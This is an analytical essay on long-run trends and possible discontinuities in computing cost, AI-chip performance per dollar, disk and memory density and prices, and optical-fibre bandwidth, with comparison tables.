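AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run datasets and found that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter century, or 78% a year. The datasets agree well for recent decades, but they are not independent. Two build on figures that the roboticist Hans Moravec collected. A third, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, draws on a list by John McCallum that Nordhaus also used in his 2007 study. The fourth is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts considered dubious.

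The estimates agree less well over longer periods. Computing per dollar has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s when measured in instructions per second. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, it grew tenfold every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per second, or FLOPS. Over 70 years, computing per dollar would grow by a factor of 10^14 at the first rate and about 10^9 at the second.

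AI Impacts then checked whether the four-year rate still held. This is harder than it sounds, because a data point that is wrong by a factor of ten hardly affects a trend covering fourteen powers of ten but can swamp five years of it. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many similar calculations in parallel and were by then the cheapest source of computation. Two measures gave similar results:

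- Peak speed per dollar, calculated from manufacturers' specifications, was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years.
- Scores on a benchmark called Passmark, divided by price, doubled every 3.7 years near the top of the list, which is tenfold in about 12 years.

Growth had apparently fallen from 78% a year to about 21%. Grace (2017) thought the slowdown was probably real but gave reasons for doubt. Although prices were falling more slowly, the GPUs of 2017 looked cheaper than the old trend would have predicted. Either AI Impacts had converted badly between measures, or there had been an unrecorded period of faster growth. The 2011–2017 data also showed no sign of slowing, so the slowdown must have happened before 2011, unless it only appeared because the measures changed.

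Other sources put a slowdown earlier, at least for ordinary processors. Thompson and Spanuth, using official price statistics, report that chip performance per dollar grew by 48% a year in 2000–2004 and by less than 10% a year after 2008. But official statistics tend to understate progress in computing. Nordhaus found much slower price declines in them than in his own series, partly because they track the prices of a computer's components rather than of the tasks it performs. Much of a computer's price is also unrelated to computation. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor.

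Coyle and Hampton measured performance directly and found slowdowns after 2005 and 2015. They report yearly changes in base-10 logarithms, which understate ordinary percentage growth. Their average rate of 1.4% a year for 2015–2022, for instance, is equivalent to about 3.3%. After conversion, many-task performance per dollar grew by 80 to 82% a year in 2000–2005, by 27 to 29% in the next decade and by 10 to 12% in 2015–2022. Single-task performance per dollar grew more slowly in every period, but in floating-point work it fell by 13% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed up the price of suitable processors, and that the pandemic's chip shortages raised it further.

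GPUs improved faster than ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton used data on 470 GPU models from the research institute Epoch AI, and their results correspond to growth of 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21% a year from 2015 to 2022. The later figure is close to AI Impacts' estimate. The earlier one suggests that the slowdown AI Impacts found was later and more gradual than the two headline rates imply.

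How fast computing as a whole became cheaper therefore depends on how much of it runs on GPUs, which nobody has measured well. Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions about the GPU share, which change only the weights in the average. If GPUs made up 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, computing per dollar grew by about 4% a year in 2015–2022. If the share grew by 30% a year, computing per dollar grew by about 21% a year.

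### AI chips and lower precision

These GPU figures and those in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) are for 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Our World in Data cautions that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision calculations. Neural networks tolerate less precise arithmetic, so they can use 16-bit numbers, which have only about three significant digits but take up half the memory and can be processed by smaller, faster circuits.

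Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores a year later. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers at once, and the first version did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Together the two changes made 16-bit calculation roughly ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also found that 16-bit tensor cores were about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, though from limited data.

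A tenfold gain in about two years is probably not a discontinuity if the trend is already fast. 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years over the whole period. At that rate, a jump to ten times the trend level equals 4.7 years of progress, less than half of the ten years AI Impacts requires. It would equal ten years only if performance had previously doubled every three years or more slowly.

The change was also more gradual in practice than the chip specifications suggest, because programmers first had to make training work with the less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, two 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of AI training and up to five to become the default.

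Over the full period, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year and 32-bit performance per dollar by 31%, before adjusting for inflation. Over 18 years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 3.5. This underestimates how much lower precision contributed, because the newer 32-bit figures include tensor cores that use a shortened number format.

The gains were in the calculations that AI needs. Performance on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often require, peaked in 2022 and then declined as NVIDIA used the chip space for other circuits. Memory improved more slowly than 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The rate at which data moves between a GPU's memory and its processor doubled only every 3.4 years, and per dollar it grew by less than 8% a year. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have therefore benefited little from the progress in FLOPS per dollar.

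Recent chips can also calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Each halving of the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so using the fastest available format in every generation adds these doublings to the trend. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is calculated this way. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that it gives nearly twice the rate of progress they found. These gains cannot continue much longer, since four bits leave little room for further halving.

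Epoch AI's newest estimate avoids most of this problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Epoch AI applied the measure to 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, and found that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gives this rate. The correction is imperfect because some chips more than double their speed when the number of bits halves. NVIDIA's B300, for example, is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

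A comparison over nine years gives a similar answer to the one over three. In 2025 NVIDIA's GB300 delivered about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 had at its launch in 2016, a gain of 49% a year. Extending AI Impacts' 2017 trend over the same period gives about a sixfold gain. The 2017 estimate may have been right about 32-bit arithmetic, which did improve slowly, but it was a poor guide to the cost of AI computation because it excluded the kind of arithmetic that chip designers were about to improve most.

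Growth since 2023 has been uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The average for 2025 was 91% above that for 2024, which equals 1.6 years of progress at the usual rate, or about seven months more than a normal year's progress. A series that tracked the best value instead of the average would look different. The best value at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, offered more than two and a half times the average performance per dollar. However, Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, whereas NVIDIA's prices include a large profit margin.

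The table brings the measures together, with all rates as ordinary yearly growth.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Course | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the median machine | Late 19th century to the 1950s | 2.4%, then 60% after the 1940s | Probable jump around 1944, then a faster rate | Nordhaus |
| Computing per dollar | 1850–2006 | About zero, then 24–110% after 1945 | Rate changes around 1944 and 1985 | Nordhaus |
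| Clock speed | 1980s to 2016 | 32–35%, then close to zero after 2004 | Rate change, slower | Nordhaus; Muehlhauser and Rieber |
| Transistors per chip | After 2004 | Still exponential, with signs of slowing | Roughly on trend | Muehlhauser and Rieber; Coyle and Hampton |
| Single-task performance per dollar | 2000–2022 | 29–43%, then 15–21% after 2005, then between −13% and 6% after 2015 | Rate changes, slower | Coyle and Hampton |
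| Many-task performance per dollar | 2000–2022 | 80–82%, then 27–29% after 2005, then 10–12% after 2015 | Rate changes, slower | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPU performance per dollar, 32-bit | 2006–2022 | 39%, then 21% after 2015 | Rate change, slower | Coyle and Hampton |
| Data-centre GPU performance per dollar, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41%, not adjusted for inflation | Tenfold step in 2016–2017, probably under ten years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
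| AI-chip performance per dollar, weighted by bits | 2023–2025 | 49% | Uneven, but no discontinuity | Epoch AI |

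## Storage density and the price of a stored byte

Disk makers progressed much like chip makers. For decades they made bits smaller and bytes cheaper, until heat made it hard to shrink the bits further. But the price of a byte also depends on the number of factories and how many buyers compete for their output, and since 2025 storage has become both denser and more expensive.

### How a disk stores a bit

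A disk platter carries a thin film of separate grains, each a tiny magnet that can point one of two ways. A write head just above the spinning platter sets the direction of a small patch of grains, and a read head later detects the pattern. According to *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), the patch's width depends on the width of the write head, and its length depends on how fast the head switches and how fast the platter moves. A bit on a 2017 disk measured about 58 by 11 nanometres, which gives a density of 1,000 gigabits per square inch.

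A smaller patch needs smaller grains, because a patch with only a few grains has ragged edges and gives a noisy signal. The patch also produces a weaker field, so it needs a more sensitive read head. The write head has to shrink too, yet its field must still be strong enough to reverse the grains' magnetization. Seagate's Trantham (2026) compares the parts at densities of 10 gigabits and 3 terabits per square inch. From the lower density to the higher, the bit's area falls about 300-fold and the write head's area falls 1,600-fold.

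Grains this small can flip from heat alone. The average time before one does so is roughly

*τ* = *τ*₀ × e^(*KV*/*kT*),

where *τ*₀ is about a nanosecond, *K* the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetization in place, *V* the volume of the grain, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. If the energy barrier *KV* is 60 times the thermal energy *kT*, a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. With a grain one third smaller, the ratio is 40 and the time drops to about seven years. With a grain half the original size, it is three hours.

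Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher *K*, but this also makes the grains harder to write, and the strongest magnetic alloys limit the field a write head can produce. Past a certain density, grains small enough to give a clean signal are either too unstable to keep data or too hard to write.

### Areal density since 1956

IBM's first disk, released in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, and its 3330 disk of 1971 stored 780,000. The Computer History Museum's *2014* reports that density grew 50% a year between the two, then about 25% a year for the next 20 years as the technology matured.

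Disks of that time had inductive read heads, in which a passing patch produces a small voltage in a coil. In 1991 disk makers began to adopt magnetoresistive heads. The electrical resistance of these heads changes with the magnetic field, and they can detect much weaker patches. Giant magnetoresistive heads, built from very thin magnetic and non-magnetic layers, followed later in the decade and were even more sensitive. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, put density growth at 60% a year after the first magnetoresistive head and 100% a year after the first giant magnetoresistive head.

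Both heads made storage density grow faster, but without a sudden jump. When density was growing 25% a year, a disk would have had to be 9.3 times as dense as forecast to count as a 10-year discontinuity. A year of 60% growth equals 2.1 years of progress at the old rate, so density gained only 1.1 years on the old trend each year. When growth later rose from 60% to 100%, density gained about half a year annually on the 60% trend. But these gains accumulate, so six years at 60% and six at 100%, roughly what happened between 1991 and 2003, would leave density 19 years ahead of the 25% trend.

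A sensitive read head allowed engineers to shrink bits, but doing so also required narrower write heads, a lower flying height, better film and electronics that could decode a fainter signal. Grochowski and Halem listed all of these among the sources of growth. They expected the 100% rate to slow, but noted that every previous limit predicted for magnetic recording had proved wrong.

The rate did slow immediately, to 39% a year in 2003–2011, according to Fontana and colleagues. By then longitudinal recording, in which the magnetization lies flat along the disk, was nearing its thermal limit. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* reports that an industry research team had put this limit at about 100 gigabits per square inch. The team calculated that perpendicular recording, in which the magnetization stands upright, could reach almost ten times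 that density. This arrangement lets the head drive a stronger field through the film, so makers can use a magnetically harder material.

Perpendicular disks went on sale in the middle of the period of 39% growth and soon reached 300 gigabits per square inch. They did not make density jump or its growth accelerate, but without them growth would probably have stalled.

Their own limit was near 1 terabit per square inch, and growth slowed before disks reached it. In the yearly figures of Fontana and colleagues, the best density was 750 gigabits per square inch in both 2011 and 2012, 900 in both 2013 and 2014, and 1,100 in 2016. The research firm IHS had allowed for a slowdown but was still too optimistic. According to eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*, it expected growth of 19% a year from 2011, which would have meant 1,800 gigabits by 2016.

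*Data Storage Trends*, an IBM survey (Lauhoff and Shahidi 2026), puts growth in disk density from 2012 to 2025 at 8.5% a year and the best density of 2025 at about 2,130 gigabits per square inch. If the 39% annual rate had continued after 2011, density would have reached about 75,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025, 35 times the actual figure. This slowdown was the largest departure from trend in the history of the disk, but like the end of rising clock speeds, it does not count as a discontinuity.

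Growth in capacity per drive slowed less than growth in density because manufacturers added platters. Fontana and colleagues report that drives went from four platters to seven or eight as capacity rose from 4 to 10 terabytes. Seagate's largest drive grew from 0.5 terabytes in 2005 to 18 in 2020, or 27% a year, according to figures in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025). Someone citing drive capacity could therefore have remained optimistic for years after bits had nearly stopped shrinking. But extra platters cost money, and a standard casing can hold only a limited number.

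Heat-assisted recording addresses the conflict between stability and ease of writing. A laser in the head heats a tiny spot of material that is normally very hard to magnetize. The spot becomes easy to magnetize while hot and stable again once it cools. Seagate began work in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023*, which also reported plans for a 50-terabyte drive by 2026. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (dshr, 2026), from a storage engineer's blog, reports that volume shipments began only in early 2025. El Batal and Prohofsky now project 50 terabytes for 2028.

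So far the new drives have not produced a jump either, although a much smaller one would now count as a discontinuity. With density growing 8.5% a year, a disk 2.3 times as dense as forecast would be a moderate discontinuity. Seagate's *Areal density* lists drives of up to 44 terabytes, against 32 for the heat-assisted drive in IBM's data a year earlier. If all of that gain came from density, it would equal about four years of progress. A lasting acceleration is possible, and dshr expects some, but a few products are not enough evidence to establish one.

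| Period | New component or method | Growth per year | Doubling time | Effect on the trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | Early disks | 50% | 1.7 years | Starting rate | Computer History Museum |
| 1971–1991 | Refinements, including thin-film heads | 25% | 3.1 years | Slower | Computer History Museum |
| 1991 to late 1990s | Magnetoresistive heads | 60% | 1.5 years | Faster, no jump | Grochowski and Halem |
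| Late 1990s to 2003 | Giant magnetoresistive heads | 100% | 1 year | Faster, no jump | Grochowski and Halem |
| 2003–2011 | Perpendicular recording | 39% | 2.1 years | Slower, but no stall | Fontana and colleagues |
| 2012–2025 | Overlapping tracks, then heat-assisted recording | 8.5% | 8.5 years | Much slower | Lauhoff and Shahidi |

### Disk prices and the Thai floods

If the cost per unit of recording surface stays constant, the price of a stored byte falls as disks get denser. Grochowski and Halem found that prices fell by 37 to 50% a year while density grew by 60 to 100%, as expected if surface cost stayed constant.

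In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that disk storage prices, which had fallen exponentially for about 30 years, rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Companies that had planned on the old trend, such as the backup provider Backblaze, struggled to offer storage at the prices they had expected.

IBM's figures are less dramatic because they divide a year's revenue by all the bytes sold, which spreads a short spike over many months. The average was 27 cents per gigabyte in 2008, then 10 cents in each of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The floods cannot fully explain why the price stayed flat, since they came in the last quarter of 2011. Fontana (2012), in *Memory Landscape for TAPE, HDD, NAND Flash*, also mentions mergers among disk makers and predicts that prices will no longer fall at their historical rates.

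He was right, although the flat period did not last. The average fell by 21% a year between 2012 and 2016, to 3.9 cents. Density was growing by only 10% a year, which alone would have lowered prices by 9% a year. Makers must therefore also have been selling each unit of surface more cheaply. After 2016 the decline slowed to about 10% a year, and the average reached 1.5 cents in 2025.

The floods set back the fall in prices by perhaps two years and did no further damage once the factories were running again. The thermal limit slowed the long-run fall in prices far more. In 2012 or 2013, a forecaster looking only at a price chart would have had trouble telling the two effects apart.

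### DRAM and the memory shortage

A computer's main memory uses DRAM, chips that store each bit as a charge on a capacitor. For 20 years, the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years, or grew 59% a year. John Hennessy and David Patterson, computer architects quoted by Muehlhauser and Rieber, say that growth slowed after 1998 to a doubling every two years, and that capacity doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

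DRAM prices also began to fall more slowly. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that prices fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but that at the rate since 2010, the same fall would take about 14 years. Capacity per dollar grew 58% a year over the whole period, but 18% a year since 2010.

Data centres for AI bought more memory than makers could supply, and the contract price of one common 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). In the third quarter, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year before, although the amount of memory shipped had risen by only about 4%. Counterpoint, a market research firm, put the average price at $1.90 per gigabit, nearly twice the peak of the previous boom in 2018, though that peak was for server modules only.

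The years-of-progress formula can also measure setbacks. At the rate since 2010, a 5.5-fold price rise undoes 10.4 years of progress, and the price should have fallen slightly over those 11 months. The chip's price in September 2026 was therefore more than 11 years behind trend. Against the faster trend from 1957 to 2020, it was between four and five years behind. The first figure would count as a moderate discontinuity if AI Impacts' classes covered setbacks. That figure is only a rough estimate because it compares a contract price with a trend that AI Impacts derived from other price data.

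Whether the shortage appears on a chart depends on how the price series is constructed. Stanford's *Memory Prices* takes the cheapest listing each month, so its line can rise. A record series like that of Nagy and colleagues plots only new lows, so the sharpest recent movement in memory prices would appear only as a gap between two data points.

Flash memory and disks also became more expensive, but by less. TechSpot (2026) reports increases of 50 to 100% for flash. StoredBits' *Hard Drive Prices Increase 40%-60% in Months* gives the only figure for disks, a rough 40 to 60% within months. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the long-run price decline at 17% a year for flash and 13% for disks. At those rates, the increases undid about two to four years of progress for flash and two and a half to three and a half for disks.

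Nothing suggests that engineers had lost the ability to make smaller memory cells. If the Thai floods are a guide, prices will fall again when capacity catches up, but forecasters disagree about when. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that in October the market researcher TrendForce still expected DRAM contract prices to rise 10 to 15% and flash prices 15 to 20% in the last quarter of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026), TrendForce expects prices to be stable from the second half of 2027 and to fall in 2028, when new factories open. Memory makers, who profit from high prices, warn of shortages until 2029 or 2030.

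### Flash memory: one product, three answers

Flash has no moving parts and stores bits as electric charge trapped in insulated cells, which keep it when the power is off. A disk has to move an arm to the right track and then turn the platter until the data comes round. Even at 15,000 revolutions a minute, the rotation alone takes two milliseconds on average. This is why, between 1987 and 2007, the capacity of a typical drive grew about 1,400-fold but the number of random accesses it could make per second grew less than sixfold.

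*The five-minute rule thirty years later*, by Appuswamy, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, starts with a 1987 disk that cost $30,000, held 180 megabytes and made 15 random accesses a second. An ordinary disk in 2007 cost $80, held 250 gigabytes and made 83 accesses a second. An early flash drive from the same year cost $1,000, held 32 gigabytes and made 6,200 accesses a second. The table compares the flash drive with the trend between the two disks, in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

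| Measure | Disk, 2007 | Flash drive, 2007 | Growth per year for disks, 1987–2007 | Flash compared with the disk trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random accesses per second | 83 | 6,200 | 8.9% | 50 years ahead |
| Random accesses per second, per dollar | 1.0 | 6.2 | 47% | 4.7 years ahead |
| Gigabytes per dollar | 3.1 | 0.032 | 93% | 7 years behind |

Flash was a moderate discontinuity in access speed, though its exact size is uncertain because the baseline rests on so few disks. Disks went from 64 accesses a second in 1997 to 83 in 2007, and at that rate the jump to flash would equal about 165 years of progress. Grochowski and Halem's chart shows accesses growing by about 25% a year after 1990, partly because of buffers that hold recent data, and at that rate the jump would equal 19 years. Both estimates exceed ten years. The jump was in the speed of storage cheap enough for ordinary computers.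 Solid-state drives built from DRAM were on sale before flash drives, so a series of the fastest storage at any price would have jumped earlier.

But the jump disappears when speed is measured per dollar. The 2007 flash drive was 75 times as fast as the disk but cost 12.5 times as much, a sixfold gain per dollar. Disk prices had been falling so quickly that a sixfold gain equaled less than five years of progress at the existing rate.

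Flash set no record for capacity per dollar, since a gigabyte of flash cost almost 100 times as much as a gigabyte of disk. The gap has narrowed since then. Lauhoff and Shahidi give about $70 per terabyte for flash chips in 2025 and $15 for disks. Finished flash drives cost about six times as much per bit as disks, according to a Western Digital estimate reported in *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (dshr, 2025). If both prices kept falling at their long-run rates, flash chips would need about another 30 years to match disks. Even then, the record for capacity per dollar would not jump, because flash would only have matched the price disks had already reached. The record would just improve slightly faster from that point.

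Flash has already overtaken disks in areal density in this way. In 2013 the best flash chip stored 850 gigabits per square inch and the best disk stored 900. A year later flash reached 1,200, less than a year ahead of the disk trend. By 2025 it had reached about 18,600, nearly nine times the density of disks, because makers stack cells in many layers. The extra layers take more processing, so prices have not fallen in proportion.

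### DNA and glass

Some experimental media could store data more densely than all of these. DNA stores data in the order of its four chemical bases, and a research group in Shenzhen has put DNA on a plastic tape. The group projects that a standard cartridge of this tape could hold 375 petabytes, about 8,500 times as much as Seagate's 44-terabyte disk, which has a somewhat larger case. But dshr notes that the researchers wrote only 156.6 kilobytes, about a ninth of a floppy disk's capacity, and took two and a half hours to recover them.

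If such a cartridge went on sale full, it would belong in Koh and Magee's series for information per unit volume. An 8,500-fold gain equals 29 to 52 years of progress at the 19 to 37% yearly growth they found for information technology. It would be the clearest discontinuity in the history of storage. The discontinuity would not appear in the cost series, because dshr estimates that DNA storage is still more than ten million times too expensive to compete with tape. Nearly all of that cost comes from synthesizing the strands.

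Glass also belongs in the volume series. A laser writes tiny structures at many depths in a transparent block, and each structure can encode several bits by how it alters polarized light. Areal density would be misleading here, because a thicker block would score higher even if the writing had not improved. IBM's *Future of Archival Storage* (2023) lists both DNA and glass as experimental, and Lauhoff and Shahidi see no viable alternative to tape, disks and flash within ten years. They work for a tape supplier, but dshr, who does not sell tape, is just as sceptical.

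Even within established technologies, laboratory results have become a poor guide to when a product will go on sale. In 2003 Grochowski and Halem expected laboratory heads to exceed the best products by a factor of two or three, which was about a year's lead at the growth rate of the time. But researchers demonstrated in 2006 the tape density that was on sale in 2022, and by 2012 they had demonstrated the disk density of 2025.

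## Communication bandwidth, from the telegraph to optical fibre

Optical fibre is an obvious place to look for evidence that new technologies make progress jump. Chip makers kept using silicon and disk makers kept using magnetic film, but communication engineers switched from electric currents in copper to light in glass. One calculation puts fibre 27 years ahead of the earlier trend, although most of that lead probably comes from gaps in the data.

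### Bit rate times distance

A signal weakens as it travels, and its pulses spread until they overlap. A repeater has to detect each pulse and send a fresh copy before the pulses become unreadable. Pulses sent at a lower rate are further apart and can spread more before they overlap, so engineers can often trade speed for distance. A high bit rate is therefore of little use if the link needs a repeater every few hundred metres.

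The usual measure is the bandwidth-distance product, the bit rate multiplied by the distance the signal covers without regeneration. In 2012 researchers set a laboratory record by sending 1.01 petabits per second (a petabit is a million gigabits) through 52 km of fibre. In 2025 a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) set another, sending 1.02 petabits per second over 1,808 km, according to NICT's *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025). The bit rate hardly changed in those 13 years, but the longer distance made the product 35 times as large.

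A weakness of the bandwidth-distance product is that it gives the same score to 1 gigabit per second over 1,000 km and 1,000 gigabits per second over 1 km, though only the first is useful for crossing an ocean. AI Impacts also tracked transatlantic cables, which all cover a similar distance.

### From copper to glass

The early electric telegraph carried a few bits per second. Coaxial cable, in which one conductor surrounds another, entered service in 1940 and could carry 300 telephone calls at once. Sending data faster requires higher frequencies, at which copper loses more of the signal. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth. Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues report in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* that one transatlantic coaxial cable lost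 about 4.5 dB per kilometre at its top frequency. By 1975 the most advanced coaxial system carried 274 megabits per second but needed a repeater about every kilometre.

Light oscillates millions of times faster than the currents in a coaxial cable, so it can carry far more data. But the glass fibres of the 1960s lost 90% of the light within a few metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham argued that impurities caused most of the loss. The American company Corning reduced the loss to below 20 dB per kilometre in 1970, and a Japanese group reached about 0.2 dB per kilometre in 1979. This increased the distance at which 1% of the light remained from about one kilometre to about 100.

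The first commercial fibre systems, in 1980, carried 45 megabits per second, which was slower than the best coaxial cable. Their only advantage on this measure was that signals could travel 10 km between repeaters. Engineers then narrowed the core until light could take only one path through it, which made pulses spread less. They also moved to infrared wavelengths that glass absorbs less.

The next obstacle was the repeater, which had to turn light into an electrical signal and back, separately for each channel. The erbium-doped fibre amplifier of 1989 strengthens light without converting it, using a laser to feed energy into a stretch of fibre containing erbium. It does not restore the shape of the pulses, but it boosts many wavelengths at once, so adding a channel no longer means adding equipment at every amplifier site. Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers* credits these amplifiers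 with reviving wavelength-division multiplexing, an older idea in which each wavelength in a fibre carries its own data. Between 1990 and 1996 the laboratory record for one fibre grew 400-fold, doubling every eight months. Gilder's forecast of a yearly tripling roughly matched the rate laboratories were then achieving.

Until the 2000s, receivers mostly detected only whether the light was on or off. A coherent receiver compares the incoming light with its own laser to measure the wave's phase as well as its strength. Each symbol, or unit of the signal, can then take 16 distinguishable forms instead of two, and so carry four bits instead of one. Engineers can double this by using both polarizations of the light. Because the receiver captures the whole wave, a processor can also undo much of the pulse spreading that occurs in the fibre. On-off systems had carried less than 0.8 bits per second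 for each hertz of spectrum, while coherent experiments approached 10 by 2010.

| System | Date | Bit rate | Distance without regeneration | Product, in gigabits per second × km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaxial cable, commercial | 1975 | 274 megabits/s | 1 km | 0.27 |
| First fibre systems, commercial | 1980 | 45 megabits/s | 10 km | 0.45 |
| Fibre with a narrow core, commercial | 1987 | 1.7 gigabits/s | 50 km | 85 |
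| 16 wavelengths with amplifiers, laboratory | 1994 | 40 gigabits/s | 1,420 km | 57,000 |
| 50 wavelengths, laboratory | 1999 | 500 gigabits/s | 4,000 km | 2.15 million |
| 640 wavelengths with coherent detection, laboratory | 2011 | 64 terabits/s | 320 km | 20 million |
| 19 cores in one fibre, laboratory | 2025 | 1.02 petabits/s | 1,808 km | 1.86 billion |

### Three tests for a jump

AI Impacts' first test covers all technologies from 1840 to 2015, using data read off a published chart. The 27-year figure for fibre assumes that earlier growth was exponential. AI Impacts puts growth in the coaxial era at about 11% a year, so 27 years of progress is a 17-fold jump. The next two or three developments, depending on how one divides the data into trends, also represent jumps of more than ten years of progress.

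But the same data also fit a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the product itself grows exponentially:

log *y* = *a* × e^(*bt*).

Against this baseline no advance reaches ten years, and AI Impacts prefers it because it fits better. There are two reasons to be wary. The curve's good fit depends on the unit, since changing from bits to megabits subtracts 6 from every base-10 logarithm, and an exponential minus a constant is no longer an exponential. An ordinary exponential keeps its growth rate in any unit. A double exponential also implies that doubling times go on shrinking. In the laboratory the product doubled about every year from 1975 to 2000, but from the record of 1999 to that of 2025 it doubled only every 2.7 years. (The 2025 record covers only fibres of standard outer diameter, so the true slowdown may be smaller.)

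A better argument against the jump is that the chart omits intermediate systems. AI Impacts believes there were better coaxial cables and worse fibres than the ones plotted, and the real step was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress. The table's figures for 1975 and 1980 are consistent with this, since the first commercial fibre was only 1.6 times as good as the best coaxial system.

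The answer also depends on whether a technology must be in service to count. According to Petrovich and colleagues, Bell Labs developed hollow metal pipes for very short radio waves, with a loss of 0.5 dB per kilometre and capacity for 476,000 telephone calls. The first commercial fibre had about six times that loss and carried nearly 700 calls. Bell abandoned the pipes in the mid-1970s because they were difficult and expensive to install. If the pipes had gone into service, the record would have jumped before fibre arrived, and the first fibre would have performed worse than they did.

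Fibre certainly raised the growth rate, from around 11% a year to around 100%, and within a decade this mattered far more than a 1.6-fold or even 17-fold step.

The second test covers fibre alone from 1975 to 2000 and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because that threshold is hard to reach on a measure that doubles every year. Even the 400-fold increase from 1990 to 1996 put fibre only 2.6 years ahead of a yearly doubling.

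AI Impacts' third test covered transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018 and again found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. The cable data came mainly from Wikipedia. Since January 2023, the page with all three tests has carried a notice that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect the overall conclusion.

### Cables across the Atlantic

| Cable | Date | Capacity | What was new |
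|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-8 | 1988 | 280 megabits/s | First transatlantic fibre cable |
| TAT-9 | 1991 | 560 megabits/s | Longer wavelength, fewer repeaters |
| TAT-12 | 1995 | 5 gigabits/s | Optical amplifiers |
| AC-1 | 1998 | 80 gigabits/s | Several wavelengths per fibre |
| VSNL Transatlantic | 2001 | 2.56 terabits/s | Many more wavelengths |
| Nuvem | 2026 | About 384 terabits/s | 16 pairs of fibres |
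| EXA Meridian | Planned for 2029 | 500 terabits/s | Not stated |
| Petal | Planned for 2029 | 1,000 terabits/s | Two cores per fibre |

Between 1995 and 2001, capacity per cable grew 512-fold, doubling every eight months. This put it about nine years ahead of the 1988–1995 trend, but the lead built up over several cables, so no single cable made a jump of close to ten years.

AI Impacts found that about 15 years of stagnation followed. It speculates that both the surge and the stagnation came from the dot-com bubble, when telecommunications companies invested heavily, built too much and then stopped buying. Other evidence supports this. The optical engineer Peter Winzer reports that the total length of installed fibre grew by 30% a year before 2000 and by 15% a year afterwards. Manufacturers still offered terabit systems after the crash but found no buyers. Engineers kept improving the technology,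 raising the laboratory record for one fibre from 11 terabits per second in 2001 to 64 in 2011. Operators could also add wavelengths to cables they already had, so traffic could grow for years without new cables.

Construction has since resumed. Google's Nuvem cable reached Portugal in July 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *New Google Transatlantic Cable Connects Portugal with the US* (2026). Its capacity is 150 times that of the 2001 cable, an increase that took 25 years. At the 1988–2001 pace of about one doubling a year, it would have taken seven. Jackson's *New 500Tbps EXA Meridian subsea fibre cable to be built* (2026) describes the next large cable, which is expected to open at the end of 2029, according to Telecompaper's *Exa announces new transatlantic cable between New Jersey, Somerset*.

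Meta's *Announcing Petal, a First-of-its-Kind Transoceanic Subsea Cable* (2026) describes a cable with twice the capacity of today's most advanced ones and calls this the "single largest generational increase" ever. The increase is the largest in absolute terms, but not proportionally. The 2001 cable had 32 times the capacity of the 1998 cable, and a doubling by 2029 would be ordinary progress even at the slower pace since 2001.

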